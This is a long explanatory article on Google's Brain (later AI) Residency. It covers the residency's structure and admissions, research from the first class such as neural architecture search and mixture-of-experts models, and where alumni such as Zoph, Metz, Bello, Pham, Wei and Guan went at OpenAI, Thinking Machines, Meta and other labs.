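# The Google Brain Residency and the AI labs its alumni went on to staff

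## What the residency was and how it trained researchers

The Google Brain Residency was a paid, one-year job in which Google trained people to do research in deep learning, the branch of machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. Google announced it in October 2015, and the first 27 residents started in June 2016. Over the next four years the programme changed its name, spread to offices around the world and grew to nearly 100 residents. Several alumni later held senior posts at OpenAI or started AI companies of their own.

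Google Brain, which ran the programme, was Google's deep learning research group. Jeff Dean, one of Google's earliest engineers, co-founded it in 2011, as a host recounts in Stanford AI Club's *Jeff Dean on Important AI Trends* (2025). In 2023 Google merged the group with DeepMind, its other large AI lab, to form Google DeepMind.

### Residents, interns and employees

A resident held a fixed-term training job and was not a student at the time. When Dean (2017), in *Submit your application by Friday, January 13th 2017*, invited applications from a mailing list for women in machine learning, he required current students to graduate before the residency began. Interns and student researchers are still studying for a degree and come for a few months. Google DeepMind's *Student Researcher Program*, for instance, takes enrolled students for 12 to 24 weeks. Regular employees have open-ended posts,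 which many residents moved into after their year ended. "Worked at Google Brain" can describe someone in any of these positions, and press accounts of AI careers often confuse residents with interns and regular Google staff.

There is decent evidence of who was a resident in the first class. Some papers have a footnote crediting the residency, and *Google Brain Residency Program* (Dean and Phillips, 2017) lists the class's papers with an asterisk beside each resident's name. The asterisks are not perfect, since George Tucker has one on a paper submitted to a conference but none on what looks like an earlier version of the same work.

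### From 27 people to nearly 100

The first class worked in Mountain View, California. Metz and Liu (2017), two members of that class, report in *The Google Brain Residency Program* that a second class of 35 arrived in July 2017. Google recruited the 2018 class under a new name, the Google AI Residency, which it had already used in a December 2017 interview with Julius Adebayo, then a resident (Google, 2017).

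The programme expanded when it was renamed. Residents could now choose between Google Brain, Google AI New York and a team working on machine perception, and Google planned to add places in Cambridge (Massachusetts), Montreal and Toronto. In October 2018, Google (2018) reported that that year's class was the first to join teams across its global offices. A year later, Meckley (2019) reported in *Highlights from the 3rd Cohort of the Google AI Residency Program* that the programme had nearly 100 residents in nine locations, and that future residents could extend their 12 months to as many as 18.

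It is unclear when or why Google stopped taking residents. Meckley invited applications for a fifth class, to start in 2020. In October of that year, Reeve (2020) wrote in *How Awa Dieng found her passion for machine learning* that applications would reopen in early 2021. A volunteer's list of such programmes, *All about AI residency* (ankitshah009), is weak evidence that they did not. It gives a Google deadline of December 19, 2019 for the 2020 intake and has no Google AI Residency under 2021, but the volunteer could easily have missed one.

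Google's Engineering Residency, whose closure NDTV reported in 2021, was a separate programme for new software engineers that had run since 2014, so its closure does not fill the gap. The two residencies are easy to confuse, especially because Reeve, who wrote the October 2020 notice about the AI residency, was the Engineering Residency's programme manager.

### Getting in

For the 2017 class, Google took applications from September 1, 2016 to January 13, 2017, planned interviews for February and promised answers by April. Dean asked for a degree at any level in a subject such as computer science, mathematics or statistics, or equivalent practical experience. Candidates also had to show that they could program, preferably in Python or C++, and that they had taken the prerequisite courses. Google's flyer for the following intake (Google, 2017) encouraged people to apply if they had research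 experience in another field, such as physics or bioinformatics, or had little research experience and wanted more. Awa Dieng, a resident in Ghana in 2020, told Reeve that the interviews had a research part and a conventional coding part.

Some residents in the first class had just finished a bachelor's degree, while others had doctorates or years in industry, in fields from computer science to biology. Melody Guan came from statistics, physics and chemistry, and told Metz and Liu that the residency was a "first exposure to both deep learning and serious programming". Joseph Antognini, a later resident, had studied the dynamics of small groups of bodies in astronomy, according to Google's *Joseph Antognini*. He took up audio and the training behaviour of neural networks.

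Many other residents already had experience in the field. Of six residents whom Google profiled for the 2018 intake, at least four had already done deep learning research, worked at an AI company or taught machine learning. Google chose whom to profile, so the six are not a fair sample, but later recruits had track records too. Jason Wei, who joined after graduating from Dartmouth College in 2020, attributes his offer to his fairly popular paper on data augmentation, which means making extra training examples by altering existing ones. All but one of the PhD programmes he applied to had rejected him. Wei calls the residency a programme for people without AI PhDs. That description fits the 2020 intake better than the first class, which included Colin Raffel, who had just finished a doctorate on machine learning and music.

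### How the year went

In the 2018 programme, as Google described it, residents spent their first two weeks in company orientation and introductory deep learning classes. Each then did a project of up to a week while staff worked out longer projects and mentors. Residents could choose from a list of proposed projects or bring their own idea. Mentors depended on the project, so a resident could have several at once and they changed as the resident's projects did.

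After that, the residency was little like a course. Raffel wrote that it was best described as a year of a PhD spent at Google Brain, either the first year (without the classes) for a newcomer or a later year for someone experienced. Residents typically began the day by reading papers for an hour or two, then wrote code to run experiments. Various researchers advised them. Google Brain had hundreds of people, so someone who had written a recent paper was often a short walk away.

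The other difference from a university was computing power. As a PhD student, Raffel had spent a good deal of time getting more speed from a single GPU, the type of chip on which researchers train neural networks. At Google, residents could easily start experiments on dozens or even hundreds of GPUs and try many more ideas and settings. They could also be "a bit more careless" before starting a run, which Raffel thought was both good and bad.

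Raffel's own projects show how uneven the year could be. The first was a network meant to discover structure in a sequence by either keeping or discarding each element. It got about 30% of speech sounds wrong on TIMIT, a speech recognition test, while the best systems got about 17% wrong. Raffel wrote this up as a short workshop paper, then used the mechanism in attention, the part of a model that weights the input elements relevant to each piece of output. Standard attention goes back over the whole input for every output element, so the computation grows with the product of the two lengths. Raffel's "monotonic" version only moves forward, so the computation grows linearly and the output can begin before the input has ended. Many Google teams already had models with attention, and Raffel could test the new version in four separate codebases. The paper appeared at ICML, one of the main machine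 learning conferences.

The lab's size had drawbacks too. Other residents and colleagues were building a very similar model at the same time, and when Raffel tried theirs on sentence summarisation, it failed to beat a simple model without attention. There were also more offers of collaboration than one person could accept.

Wei remembers a harsher residency, with "a lot of pressure" to produce work because residents who did well could stay on permanently. For a few weeks, Wei did more than 40 hours of concentrated coding a week. Wei still calls the residency probably the biggest jumpstart of their career so far. The programme may have become more competitive by 2020, or Wei and Raffel may have wanted different things from it. Raffel already had a doctorate and had planned to leave for a postdoctoral post.

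At the end of the residency, residents took a regular job at Google, started a PhD or went elsewhere. Metz and Liu wrote, without giving numbers, that many of the first class were staying on the Google Brain team, while others were leaving for PhDs at universities such as Stanford, Berkeley and Oxford. Jasmine Collins, who came straight from an undergraduate degree, told Google (2017) that the year had settled the decision to go to graduate school. Raffel dropped the postdoc and stayed as a research scientist, mainly for the freedom to choose problems and publish.

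### What the first class published

Seven months into the program, Dean and Phillips reported that residents had submitted 21 papers. Eight had been accepted, five of them at BayLearn, a regional machine learning meeting, and fourteen were under review at ICLR, a leading deep learning conference. The total of 21 seems slightly high. The list has 23 entries, but two titles appear twice because they went to a workshop and then to ICLR, and at least one other pair seems to be the same project under slightly different names.

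By July 2017 the class had published over 30 papers, with another 18 under review. ICLR had accepted 15 and ICML 11, and the rest were spread over conferences on vision, language, robotics, music and biology. That is more than one published paper per resident, though some residents had never trained a neural network before. Every paper on the January list also has at least one author who was not a resident, often a senior one. For example, the resident Azalia Mirhoseini worked with Noam Shazeer, Dean and others on a paper about a very large mixture of experts, a network design in which each input activates only some parts of the network, so the model can grow without a matching rise in computation. The paper counts therefore reflect the work of residents and mentors together, and their contributions can't be cleanly separated.

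### An example: neural architecture search

*Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2016), one of the 14 ICLR submissions, is an especially good example of what the residency made possible. Barret Zoph, a resident in the first class, wrote it with Quoc Le, a researcher at Google Brain. At the time, experts designed neural networks largely by hand, choosing how many layers to use, what kind, and how to connect them. Zoph and Le trained one network to design others.

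The designing network, which they call the controller, writes out a design as a string of choices. For an image classifier it picks the height and width of the filters in the first layer, then the number of filters, and so on through the layers, with each choice depending on the earlier ones. A program builds the resulting "child" network, trains it, and measures its accuracy on images held back from training. That accuracy is the controller's reward. The aim is to find controller parameters $\theta_c$ that make the expected reward as high as possible:

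$$J(\theta_c) = E_{P(a_{1:T};\,\theta_c)}[R]$$

Here $a_1$ to $a_T$ are the choices that make up one design, $P$ is the probability that the controller gives them, and $R$ is the accuracy of the trained child. Ordinary training does not work on this objective, because the accuracy is not a differentiable function of the controller's parameters. Zoph and Le therefore used REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning rule from 1992, which estimates the direction of improvement from a batch of $m$ designs:

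$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}(R_k - b)\,\nabla_{\theta_c}\log P(a^{(k)};\,\theta_c)$$

In this formula, $a^{(k)}$ is the whole string of choices in design $k$, $R_k$ is the reward for that design, and $b$ is a moving average of earlier accuracies. The update makes a design's choices more likely if it did better than that average and less likely if it did worse. Subtracting $b$ makes the estimate less noisy without biasing it. For the image experiments, Zoph and Le cubed the accuracy before using it as the reward, which stretches differences near the top. The one-point gap between 94% and 95%, for example, becomes about 2.7 points.

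Each child network took hours to train, so Zoph and Le trained 800 at a time on 800 GPUs. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten categories, the controller tried 12,800 designs. The best final model got 3.65% of test images wrong, against 3.74% for a comparable network designed by people. Another hand-designed network had reached 3.46%, using a technique for saving parameters that Zoph and Le had left out. Parts of the 3.65% model were also designed by hand. Zoph and Le fixed the position of two pooling layers, which shrink the image representation, and then added 40 filters to every layer. Before they added the filters, the error was 4.47%.

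The language result was stronger. On the Penn Treebank, a small collection of text, they searched for a new recurrent cell, the unit that a network applies repeatedly as it reads a sequence. Their largest model reached a perplexity of 62.4. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better. The previous best was 66.0, from a model less than half the size, but a version of the new model roughly as small as that one still scored 64.0. They also compared the controller with random search, a simple baseline that is often hard to beat. The controller's best design was better than random search's, and so was the average of its top designs.

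Both records fell long ago, but the paper's influence lasted longer. According to *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of the field, the paper started the modern revival of automated network design. The survey reports that the work used 800 GPUs for two weeks. On a single GPU, which is what Raffel had as a doctoral student, the same computation would take about thirty years. Zoph released the paper in November 2016, five months after the first residents arrived. A new researcher at a university might have had the same idea, but few labs could have spared the machines to test it.

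Even by Google's standards, the method needed a lot of computing power on large datasets. In *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition*, Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues (2018) searched for a small building block on a small dataset and reused it on a larger one. Hieu Pham, another resident from the first class, worked on a version that needed less computation because the candidate networks shared weights, so each new design did not have to be trained from scratch.

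## Where the first class of 27 went

Google does not seem to have published a full list of its first class, but most of it can be pieced together. Dean and Phillips's list of papers marks 17 residents with asterisks: Irwan Bello, Denny Britz, Akosua Busia, Jasmine Collins, Justin Gilmer, David Ha, Luke Metz, Azalia Mirhoseini, Ofir Nachum, Augustus Odena, Gabriel Pereyra, Hieu Pham, Cinjon Resnick, Samuel Schoenholz, George Tucker, Kelvin Xu and Barret Zoph. Metz and Liu add Yun Liu, Melody Guan and Corey Lynch. Colin Raffel and Ryan Dahl both wrote about the year afterwards, Dahl in *Google Brain Residency*, which brings the total to 22.

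Alex Irpan and Ayush Sekhari very probably belonged to the first class too. A short DeepAI profile lists Irpan as completing the residency in 2017, and only the first class finished that year. Stackforce's profile of Sekhari lists a Google Brain residency from June 2016 to June 2017. Neither is a strong source, since profile sites like these tend to copy or infer what they publish.

The programme's own list of papers, Google Research's *Google Brain Residency*, offers a check. It has 43 papers and does not mark which authors were residents. Some were not, such as Marc Pickett, who had been a Google software engineer since 2014, according to The Org's *Marc Pickett*. But 39 of the papers have at least one author among the 22 residents above, and another is listed without authors. Of the remaining three, Irpan is an author of one and Sekhari of another, as one would expect if every paper on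 the list had at least one resident as an author.

The third has David Dohan as an author, so Dohan was probably a resident too. The Org's *David Dohan* says Dohan started at Google in June 2016, the month the class arrived, but does not mention the residency. Dieterich Lawson is an author on four of the papers, but each also has a known resident as an author, so the same reasoning does not show whether Lawson was a resident. That makes 24 residents identified with reasonable confidence, with Dohan likely and Lawson possible. At least one member of the class remains unidentified.

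### Careers after the residency

A handful of residents have careers documented up to 2026, and most of them changed employers often. Bello stayed at Google Brain until 2022, then joined the founding team of Character.ai, a company whose users chat with invented characters. By Bello's own timeline, Bello then joined the early ChatGPT team at OpenAI and later the start-up Reflection AI. At Reflection AI, Bello led post-training, which teaches a text-predicting model to follow instructions and behave as intended. In 2026 Bello was "starting something new".

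Pham earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon between 2017 and 2021, worked at Google Brain and at a start-up called Augment Computing, and joined Elon Musk's xAI in August 2024. According to Tuoi Tre News, a Vietnamese news site, Pham was working on power fluctuations in xAI's Colossus supercomputer before officially starting there. Pham later moved to OpenAI and left in February 2026.

Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz all left OpenAI for Thinking Machines Lab, which former OpenAI executive Mira Murati started in 2025, and returned to OpenAI in January 2026, as Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati's AI Startup* (2026). That August, Google named Zoph a vice president of research, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI前研究员巴雷特·佐夫重返谷歌，助力Gemini研发* (2026). Metz joined Meta the same month, as Fried reported in *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (2026).

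Sekhari took a different path, with a summer at Goldman Sachs, a PhD at Cornell and then a postdoctoral post at MIT.

The table lists these careers alongside what is known about the rest of the class. "Not checked" means that no search was done, not that a search found nothing.

| Resident | Before the residency | First step afterwards | Latest documented position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irwan Bello | Master's in applied mathematics; graduate student at Stanford | Stayed at Google | Starting something new (2026) |
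| Akosua Busia | Bachelor's in mathematical and computational science | Not checked | Not checked |
| Jasmine Collins | Bachelor's degree | Planned graduate school | Not checked |
| Ryan Dahl | Software engineer; created Node.js | Not checked | Co-founder of the company behind Deno, software for running JavaScript |
| Melody Guan | Statistics, physics and chemistry | Graduate study in computer science at Stanford | Safety research at OpenAI; current post not checked |
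| Alex Irpan | Bachelor's in mathematics and computer science | Stayed at Google | Google DeepMind (2023) |
| Yun Liu | Not checked | Software engineer at Google | Not checked |
| Luke Metz | Co-wrote the DCGAN paper | Research associate at Google | Meta (August 2026) |
| Hieu Pham | Computer science degree from Stanford | PhD at Carnegie Mellon | Left OpenAI (February 2026) |
| Colin Raffel | PhD on machine learning and music | Research scientist at Google | Professor at the University of Toronto |
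| Samuel Schoenholz | Not checked | Not checked | OpenAI (January 2026) |
| Ayush Sekhari | Summer intern at Cambridge | PhD at Cornell, after a summer in finance | Postdoctoral researcher at MIT (early 2026) |
| Barret Zoph | Machine translation research | Stayed at Google | Vice president of research at Google (August 2026) |
| Britz, Gilmer, Ha, Lynch, Mirhoseini, Nachum, Odena, Pereyra, Resnick, Tucker, Xu | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

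Of the 24, six stayed at Google when their year ended, and four went on to graduate study or planned to. What the other 14 did first is unknown. These counts fit Metz and Liu's remark that many were staying, but they are too incomplete to calculate the percentage who stayed.

At least six of the 27 (22%) worked at OpenAI at some point: Bello, Guan, Metz, Pham, Schoenholz and Zoph. Dohan, who has been there since February 2023, would make seven. At least two went into academia: Sekhari at MIT, and Raffel, who became a professor at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill and then at the University of Toronto. Dahl left research to return to software, and announced Deno, a program for running JavaScript, in 2018. Many of the class's later careers are unknown, so others could easily have left research too.

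Zoph, Metz and Dahl are fairly clearly co-founders of companies, while Schoenholz and Bello have a looser claim. 凤凰网 calls Zoph and Metz co-founders of Thinking Machines Lab and Schoenholz an employee, but Fortune (2026) puts all three on the founding team. Dahl later co-founded the company behind Deno. Bello was on the founding teams of Character.ai and Reflection AI, which may mean little more than being an early hire.

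The true number is probably higher, because the counts above leave out links that still need confirming. Some of the residents in the table's last row have been linked with well-known companies: Ha with Sakana AI, a research company in Tokyo; Mirhoseini with Ricursive Intelligence, a chip design start-up; Pereyra with Harvey, which makes software for lawyers; and Odena with Adept, which worked on AI agents. Lynch has a reported link to the robot maker Figure, and Nachum to OpenAI.

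### How long they stayed at Google

The residents who joined rival companies did so years after the residency. Zoph moved to OpenAI in August 2022, about six years and two months after the first class started. Bello also left Google in 2022. If Dohan was a resident, that is a third case, six years and eight months after the start. Pham joined xAI more than eight years after the class began, but a doctorate took up several of those years.

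These figures may reflect the market more than the residency. The whole class arrived in the same month, so there is no way to tell whether people tend to leave after about six years or whether 2022 and 2023 were good years to leave Google. Eric Jang, who did not come through the residency, left at about the same time. In *Leaving Google Brain* (2022), he describes joining the robotics team straight from university, without a PhD, and staying 2,097 days, or about five and three-quarter years.

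The residency was a small part of Zoph and Bello's time at Google. Each spent roughly five years there as a regular researcher before leaving.

### Some alumni of later classes

Meckley wrote in 2019 that alumni had gone into PhD programmes, academia, non-profits and industry, and that many had become full-time Google researchers. Trevor Gale did the residency in 2018, began a PhD at Stanford in 2019 and rejoined Google Brain in 2022 to work on computer architecture, according to Google Research's *Trevor Gale*. Atish Agarwala, a former physics PhD student at Stanford, joined the 2019 class and became a research scientist at Google DeepMind. A condensed-matter physicist from Berkeley took a similar path after the 2017 class.

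Anthropic employs at least one former resident. This person, too, held a regular Google job before moving, as a staff research engineer at Google DeepMind. The later classes produced hundreds of alumni, so a few examples can't show how common any of these paths was.

### How much of this was the residency's doing

At least six of the class of 27 went to OpenAI. That is a large share, but it may reflect a selection effect rather than the training. Google chose the residents, some of whom were already doing well, and they may have succeeded whatever the programme taught them.

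Zoph had worked on machine translation with Kevin Knight and Daniel Marcu at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute, according to Zoph's own page. Metz had co-written the 2015 DCGAN paper, which described a more reliable way to train generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes images and another is trained to tell them from real ones. Metz continued this line of research in the residency, where Metz's first paper was about the same kind of network. Raffel already had a doctorate in machine learning.

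Dahl was already well known in software for creating Node.js, which lets programmers run JavaScript outside a web browser. But Dahl had little experience of machine learning, and joined the residency after playing with TensorFlow, Google's software for building neural networks. Dahl's account of the year gives a good idea of what an excellent programmer still had to learn.

Dahl wanted to restore old films, and began with the problem of enlarging small photographs. A network trained to keep each pixel as close as possible to the original tends to output a blurry average of the plausible answers. Dahl's team turned to PixelCNN, which generates an image one pixel at a time, basing each pixel on the ones before it, so it can produce a single sharp answer. But images much larger than 64 by 64 pixels could take hours to generate.

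Dahl tried hundreds of configurations before finding the one the team published. The usual way of scoring such images favoured blurry ones, because their pixels were closer on average to the original. Comparing the probabilities that PixelCNN gave to different images did not work either, so the team asked people which images looked more real.

Other projects failed. A network meant to distinguish primes from other numbers learned only obvious rules, such as that a number ending in zero is not prime.

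Dahl got two conference papers out of the year, one on enlarging images and one on colouring black-and-white ones. This is good evidence that a newcomer with almost no machine learning experience could produce publishable work within twelve months, at least with experienced co-authors. Dahl still did not feel like an expert, and wrote that the difficulties showed "how much experience is needed to effectively train these beasts". Dahl also suspected that researchers with less computing power would have to design their models more cleverly. If so, Google's hardware, which Raffel considered one of the main advantages of being there, may have both helped and hindered the residents' training.

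The best evidence that the residency changed careers is that some residents changed their plans. Guan had intended to do a PhD in statistics but, after a first exposure to deep learning in the residency, enrolled in computer science at Stanford instead. Irpan, who had decided not to apply for PhDs, took the residency to try research for one more year and was still at Google six years after finishing it. Raffel gave up a postdoctoral position to stay.

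Selection explains these cases less well. Google may have picked people who would have succeeded at something, but Guan might well have succeeded as a statistician. However, the evidence comes from a handful of people describing their own decisions, and Guan's statement appeared in a Google post that also advertised the next intake. Irpan had also done undergraduate research in a leading machine learning lab at Berkeley and might have found another way into the field.

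The residency is harder to credit with the particular skills that frontier labs, the companies training the most capable models, later wanted. In 2016 and 2017, Zoph and Bello mostly used reinforcement learning to design networks and training methods, and large language models came later. Near the end of their time at Google, they helped lead ST-MoE, a paper on making large mixture-of-experts models more stable to train and easier to adapt to new tasks. Bello calls their 269-billion-parameter model the largest of its type trained up to that point. This work seems to have prepared them for OpenAI much more directly than anything in their residency papers.

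Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer co-authored ST-MoE, and both had already worked with a resident, Mirhoseini, on the mixture-of-experts paper from the first year. The residency put newcomers in the same building as Dean and Shazeer, and some stayed long enough to benefit. Some of the program's value may have been in helping residents get hired.

The moves in the count were also not independent. Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz went to Thinking Machines Lab and back to OpenAI together, so one good working relationship could account for several entries in the table. Famous alumni are also the easiest to find. Axios ran a story when Metz joined Meta, but a former resident who takes a data science job at an insurance company would not make the news. Because the later careers of so many of the class are untraced, the documented part probably makes the class look more successful than it was.

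Working at Google may also have mattered more than the residency did. For The Information, Akash Pasricha reviewed the work histories of the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere, which builds language models for businesses, and found that Google "popped up over and over again", especially its Brain and DeepMind teams. The article covers Google employment in general. Cohere co-founder Aidan Gomez, for example, had been an intern at Google Brain, not a resident.

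If former Google researchers in general often went on to lead AI companies, residents would need to have done better than their colleagues for the residency to deserve much separate credit. Nobody seems to have made that comparison. It would be better still to compare residents with applicants who narrowly missed a place, since the two groups should have been about equally strong at the start, but probably only Google could do that.

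## Residents who joined OpenAI and where they moved next

Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz started the residency together in June 2016 and were still changing jobs together nearly ten years later. They parted ways in the summer of 2026.

| Date | Zoph | Metz | Schoenholz |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2016 | Starts the residency | Starts the residency | Starts the residency |
| August 2022 | Moves from Google to OpenAI | Also moves from Google to OpenAI, date unknown | Joins OpenAI, date unknown |
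| 2024 | Leaves OpenAI in September | Leaves OpenAI | Leaves OpenAI, date unknown |
| February 2025 | Co-founder and chief technology officer of Thinking Machines Lab | Co-founder | Member of the founding team |
| January 2026 | Returns to OpenAI | Returns to OpenAI | Returns to OpenAI |
| June 2026 | Leaves OpenAI | Still at OpenAI | Not documented |
| August 2026 | Vice president of research at Google DeepMind | Meta Superintelligence Labs | Not documented |

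Zoph's stays got shorter each time. Zoph spent six years at Google and then about two at OpenAI, rising to vice president of research there, according to The Next Web's *Barret Zoph is going back to Google*. Zoph then stayed at the start-up for less than a year after its launch. The second spell at OpenAI, as head of enterprise AI sales, lasted five months, according to The Verge's *Barret Zoph is out at OpenAI again after just five months*. WinBuzzer's *Barret Zoph Leaves OpenAI Again After Five-Month Return* (2026) dates the exit to June 19. OpenAI confirmed it, but nobody has explained it publicly.

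Metz now reports to Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI work. Meta has not announced what Metz will do there, according to The Next Web's *Meta hired Luke Metz seven months after OpenAI hired him back*. As of December 2026, Schoenholz's last documented job is at OpenAI. He and Metz both reported to Zoph there, according to Neowin's *Thinking Machines Lab CTO Barret Zoph returns to OpenAI in surprise move* (2026), so Schoenholz must at least have gotten a new manager when Zoph left.

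### Why they left Thinking Machines

Thinking Machines and OpenAI gave different accounts of Zoph's exit in January. Murati wrote publicly only that Thinking Machines had "parted ways" with Zoph. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) cites a report in Core Memory that Murati told staff the company had dismissed Zoph for "unethical conduct". Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, wrote in a staff memo that Zoph had told Murati two days earlier about possibly leaving, that Murati had then fired Zoph, and that OpenAI did not share the concerns about Zoph's conduct.

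That dispute does not explain why Metz and Schoenholz also left. In Fortune, Kahn and Goldman suggest pay, computing power and unclear product plans as possible reasons, and the evidence for each is quite different.

The most direct evidence is for pay, though it comes from one unnamed former OpenAI researcher in touch with staff at Thinking Machines, who said the departures had "more to do with money than otherwise". This explanation makes sense, because a young lab can offer shares that might one day be worth billions, but it can't match the cash that Meta, Google or OpenAI pays. Google and Meta shares are also easy to sell, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had talked about going public.

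Kahn and Goldman cite no source, named or unnamed, with knowledge of Thinking Machines on the question of computing power. They infer from the wider market that smaller labs may have trouble getting enough chips, because Nvidia gives priority to the big labs, which buy so many, and Google makes its own. That could be true of Thinking Machines, but there is no sign that it is why these three left.

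The product explanation rests partly on public facts. At OpenAI, the three joined Simo's product side of the company rather than Mark Chen's research side. By January, Thinking Machines had released one product, Tinker, which helps developers adapt open models to particular tasks, and had said little about its business plans. But the claim that its employees were frustrated about this comes from the same former OpenAI researcher, who added that the company had since sorted it out. The researcher also suggested that Simo was hiring Thinking Machines' founders to disrupt its fundraising.

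Their later moves do not settle why they left. If Zoph wanted to work on products, the sales job was close to that, but Zoph left it after five months for a research post. Metz went to Meta, which Kahn and Goldman single out for its large cash offers, but no one has reported what Meta paid. The founders' shares were probably worth a great deal, and The Next Web doubts that pay elsewhere fully explains why people would give them up. In November 2026 the company was preparing to raise $5 billion at a valuation of up to $40 billion, even though a third of the team had left (Стаценко, 2026, *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*). It is unknown how many of their shares the three got to keep.

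Two founders who had not been residents also left the company. Andrew Tulloch went to Meta in late 2025, and Lilian Weng returned to OpenAI in July 2026, according to *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days* (Constantin, 2026). The departures therefore probably had more to do with the company and the job market than with ties between former residents, though those ties might still explain why the three former residents moved on the same day.

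### Mixture of experts

Labs want such people for more than what is in their papers. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* lists judgement about which ideas to pursue, experience running enormous experiments, and the ability to attract other researchers. Zoph's experience with large experiments is the easiest of these to trace, because much of it came from mixture-of-experts work that Google published.

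Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, built a layer out of many small networks, the experts, and a gating network that chooses among them. For an input $x$, the output of the layer is

$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{n} G(x)_i\,E_i(x)$$

where $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$ and $G(x)_i$ is the weight that the gating network gives it. The gating network scores all $n$ experts, keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the other weights to zero. The computer can skip every expert with a weight of zero, which is where the saving comes from.

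The main difficulty was keeping all the experts in use. The gating network tended to pick the same few, which then got more training, improved faster, and received even more of the inputs. Shazeer and colleagues added random noise to the scores and penalized uneven use.

They tested the design on 829 million words of news text. A model with 4,096 experts, four of them active for each word, had 24% lower perplexity than ordinary models that needed about as much computation. The best published model had reached a perplexity of 34.7 after ten passes through the data. A mixture-of-experts model reached 34.1 with about 6% as much computation per word, and a larger one reached 28.0 with slightly less computation than the published model. The biggest layers in the paper had up to 137 billion parameters, while the best published model on this test had about 151 million, excluding its word tables.

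A footnote lists Mirhoseini, then a resident, and Krzysztof Maziarz, a student in Kraków, as equally major contributors.

Four years later, Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, simplified the method and put it into the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. Shazeer's group had guessed in 2017 that each input needed at least two experts, because otherwise the gating network, or router, would have nothing to compare and could not learn. The new paper sent each token (a word or piece of a word) to just one. The router first turns its scores for the $N$ experts, $h_1$ to $h_N$, into probabilities:

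$$p_i(x) = \frac{\exp(h_i)}{\exp(h_1) + \dots + \exp(h_N)}$$

It then picks the expert $i^*$ with the highest probability, and the layer's output is

$$y = p_{i^*}(x)\,E_{i^*}(x)$$

Multiplying by the probability lets the router learn. If an expert's output helps the model, training raises the probability of choosing that expert for similar tokens.

With only one choice per token, uneven use is still a danger. Fedus and colleagues added this penalty to the training objective:

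$$\text{loss} = \alpha N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i$$

Here $f_i$ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert $i$, $P_i$ is the average probability that the router gives that expert, and $\alpha$ is 0.01. If 128 experts share the work equally, the penalty is 0.01. If the router sends every token to the same expert with probability 1, the penalty is 1.28. Each expert also has a fixed capacity, and tokens that overflow it skip the layer. Typically, fewer than 1% of tokens did.

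"Switch Transformers" compared its models with T5, a family of Google language models by Colin Raffel, another resident from the first class, and colleagues. With the same computing resources, Switch models trained up to seven times as fast as the smaller T5 models. The paper also described models with up to a trillion parameters and reported a fourfold speed-up over the largest T5.

The gain over the older kind of mixture of experts was much smaller. With each model at its best setting, a Switch model, which used one expert per token, took 62.8 hours to reach a fixed level of quality, while a model that used two took 68.7 hours. Using one expert was better partly because it was simpler and needed less computation.

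Part of "Switch Transformers" is about keeping training stable. Computers work faster with less precise numbers, but when Fedus and colleagues used a 16-bit format throughout, training broke down. They found that only the router needed 32-bit numbers, and with that change training was stable and about 20% faster than with 32-bit numbers everywhere. This kind of knowledge is hard to get without a very large computer, and it is plausibly part of why OpenAI hired Zoph the following year. OpenAI has not published enough about the models behind ChatGPT to tell how much of it he used there.

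### Post-training for ChatGPT

Zoph joined OpenAI about three months before it released ChatGPT in November 2022. According to 凤凰网, Zoph ran the post-training team day to day and worked on turning OpenAI's base models into products.

To train ChatGPT, OpenAI had people write example conversations for the model to imitate, and then rank different answers to the same question. OpenAI trained a second model to predict these rankings and used its predictions as the reward in reinforcement learning, which made the chatbot more likely to give answers that people would rank highly.

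As a resident, Zoph used reinforcement learning for neural architecture search, with the accuracy of a trained network as the reward. ChatGPT's training used the same basic method of trying something, scoring it, and making high-scoring choices more likely, but the reward came from people's preferences. When Google rehired Zoph in 2026, its spokesperson said Zoph would bring expertise in reinforcement learning and post-training to the Gemini team. So the residency project may have been more useful at OpenAI than its subject suggests.

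OpenAI had published most of the method in early 2022, before Zoph joined, so the team was improving and running something others had already worked out. How much Zoph personally contributed to ChatGPT is not documented.

### Jason Wei and Melody Guan

Jason Wei's residency was much more closely connected to his later work than Zoph's was. *Jason Wei CV* lists a post as AI Resident from October 2020 to December 2021, in a later class than Zoph's, then three regular research jobs at Google and a move to OpenAI in February 2023. Wei's personal page from the residency already listed a paper on instruction tuning, written with Quoc Le and others. Instruction tuning means training a language model on many tasks phrased as instructions so that it can follow instructions for tasks it has not seen. Frontier labs soon needed this method, and it became a standard part of post-training.

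Wei's best-known paper came shortly afterwards and showed that large language models solve harder problems if they first write out the intermediate steps, which Wei and colleagues called a chain of thought. Le co-wrote that paper too. Wei wrote another paper with Zoph, Dean and Fedus about abilities that appear only in larger models.

Wei later left OpenAI for Meta and stayed there only about a year, according to 信報財經新聞's *AI丨Meta TBD Lab研究員Jason Wei過檔招聘初創Mercor*. 机器之心's *思维链之父Jason Wei离开Meta，加盟200亿美元AI独角兽* (2026) reported that Brendan Foody, chief executive of the start-up Mercor, announced on November 18, 2026, that Wei was joining. Wei is to be chief scientist of Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data for AI companies. Wei said he moved because data would shape the field as more companies train their own models. Investors had valued Mercor at $20 billion the week before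 the announcement.

Guan, who had joined the residency's first class from statistics, was the first author of OpenAI's *Deliberative Alignment* paper in December 2024, and Wei was a co-author. The method depends on models that reason in a chain of thought. It teaches them the safety rules directly, whereas earlier safety training mostly showed models examples of good and bad answers, from which they had to infer the rules.

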